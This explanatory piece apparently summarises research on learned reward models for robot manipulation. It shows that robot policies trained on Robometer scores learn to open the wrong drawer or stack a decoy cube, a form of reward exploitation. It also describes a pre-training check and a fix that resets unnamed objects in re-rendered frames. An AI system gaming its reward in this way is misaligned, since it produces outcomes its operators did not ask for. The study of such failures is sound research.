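Most failures were easy to recognise because hardly anything had happened, and these easy cases raised the average. Even a large benchmark would hide the problem in the same way if it were full of such failures.

Reporting the two kinds of failure separately would help but wouldn't be enough. In the invented example, successes always outscore wrong-object failures, so both AUROC figures would be a perfect 1, yet wrong-object failures would still rise from 14% to 25%. The size of that rise depends on how far wrong-object failures outscore the runs they replace.

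This also limits what we can conclude from an encouraging result in *RoboReward*. In three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out videos led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. That finding is compatible with the drawer results, where success rose, because a success rate counts doing nothing and opening the wrong drawer as the same failure.

### Predicting which cubes the robot would stack

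The explanation needs only the initial policy's runs and their scores, so the researchers could test it by making predictions before training. They used a second simulated task, in which the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby.

The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position rather than its colour. When it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the requested cube, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if a nearly red decoy was always in that position.

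| Requested cube | Decoy | Average score, correct stack | Average score, wrong stack | Wrong-object stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | Nearly red | 0.55 | 0.67 | 20% → 69% |
| Second position | Nearly red | 0.73 | 0.52 | 18% → 0% |
| First position | Nearly red or blue | 0.67 | about 0.45 | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the last arrangement, Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube. The policy chose positions in much the same way for both decoys, so the low scores for blue also made it less likely to stack the nearly red one.

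The researchers turned this into a pre-training check. A laboratory runs the initial policy, labels each outcome, scores the runs, and sees whether wrong-object failures outscore the runs they compete with. This takes between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 to train the policy once. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, although the researchers made two of the predictions after training. The studies cover only two tasks, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

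Choosing the right comparison takes some understanding of the policy. In the second arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all runs. Going by the comparison used for the drawers, wrong stacks should have become more common, but they disappeared. The check also depends on somebody thinking of the failure and labelling it, and it can't measure a failure that the initial policy never produces.

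### Putting the other drawers back

If the check predicts trouble, the reward has to change, because training more gently won't fix it. In a series of runs from a different initial policy, wrong-object failures rose along with success at every stage of training.

The researchers' fix removes the visible result of moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they load the saved simulator state for each of the eight frames, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting place, and leave the robot and the named objects as they were. They then render the frames again and give them to the same Robometer with the same instruction. In the drawer task, the upper and lower drawers therefore always appear in their original positions.

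With these re-rendered pictures, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. On the physical robot, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as the ordinary Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared.

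Regenerating the pictures without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the initial policy's 88 successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer.

The repair needs no labelled outcomes, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit each moment of a run. The policies on the physical robot had learned in simulation. A laboratory that trains directly on a real robot would need some way of editing images to put a drawer back in recorded footage. Someone, or some program, also has to decide which objects the instruction names. This is easy for "open the middle drawer" but hard for "make room on the shelf", where the robot has to move things that nobody mentioned.

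A more serious limitation is that the repair hides side effects. If a robot opened the middle drawer and knocked over a glass, the pictures would show the glass upright, and the robot could still get a high score. A reward based on true completion of the drawer task would ignore the glass too. Neither reward would teach a robot to be careful around other objects, so a laboratory would need a separate score for damage.

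Where labels are available, another option is to train a small classifier to recognise success. When a classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer runs supplied the reward, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. But this classifier works for only one task.

### Apparent intent or apparent progress

A robot that reaches confidently for a handle and pulls a drawer open seems to be trying to follow the instruction. Robometer's high scores for the wrong drawer might reflect this apparent intention. They might also reflect apparent progress, since a drawer has opened and the final image resembles a success.

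The researchers did not set out to separate these explanations, but two of their tests help. In one, they kept the pictures from 3,584 drawer runs and changed only the instruction:

| Instruction | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score when only the upper drawer opened far enough to count |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
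| "open the bottom drawer" | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Robometer's scores clearly reflect the difference between opening a drawer and picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, the runs that had opened it scored no higher than before, and the runs that had opened the middle drawer scored even higher. If the scores depended on which drawer the robot seemed to be aiming for, they should have changed in the opposite direction. RoboReward-8B also gave higher scores to opening the middle drawer when the instruction named the top one.

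Robometer's training may explain this. A video of a different task often shows a different action or a different room, so a model can learn to reject it without checking which of several similar objects the robot touched. The researchers recommend adding harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

The instruction test doesn't rule out a vaguer intent, such as trying to open any drawer. The re-rendered pictures are evidence against that. They keep the arm in exactly the same positions but put the upper drawer back where it started. If the scores had depended on the arm's movement, they should have stayed high, but they fell by more than two-thirds. Most of the credit therefore seems to have come from the visible change in the drawer's position.

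This evidence isn't conclusive. Eight still pictures show little of how an arm moves, and an arm that pulls without moving the drawer may look as if it has missed the handle. Both tests also measure only the score, so they can't establish whether the model represents anything like an intention. A model that had inferred the robot's goal could produce the same score as one that had only learned what open drawers look like.

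People thought the simulated hand had grasped an object because the camera hid the gap between the hand and the object. In the drawer case, the pictures showed which drawer had moved, so a second camera would probably not have solved the problem.

A more direct test would separate the robot's aim from its effect. In one video, the robot would grip the middle drawer's handle and pull, but the drawer would be locked. In another, it would reach for something else and accidentally push the upper drawer open with its elbow. An evaluator that rewards apparent intent should score the first video higher, while one that rewards apparent progress should score the second higher.
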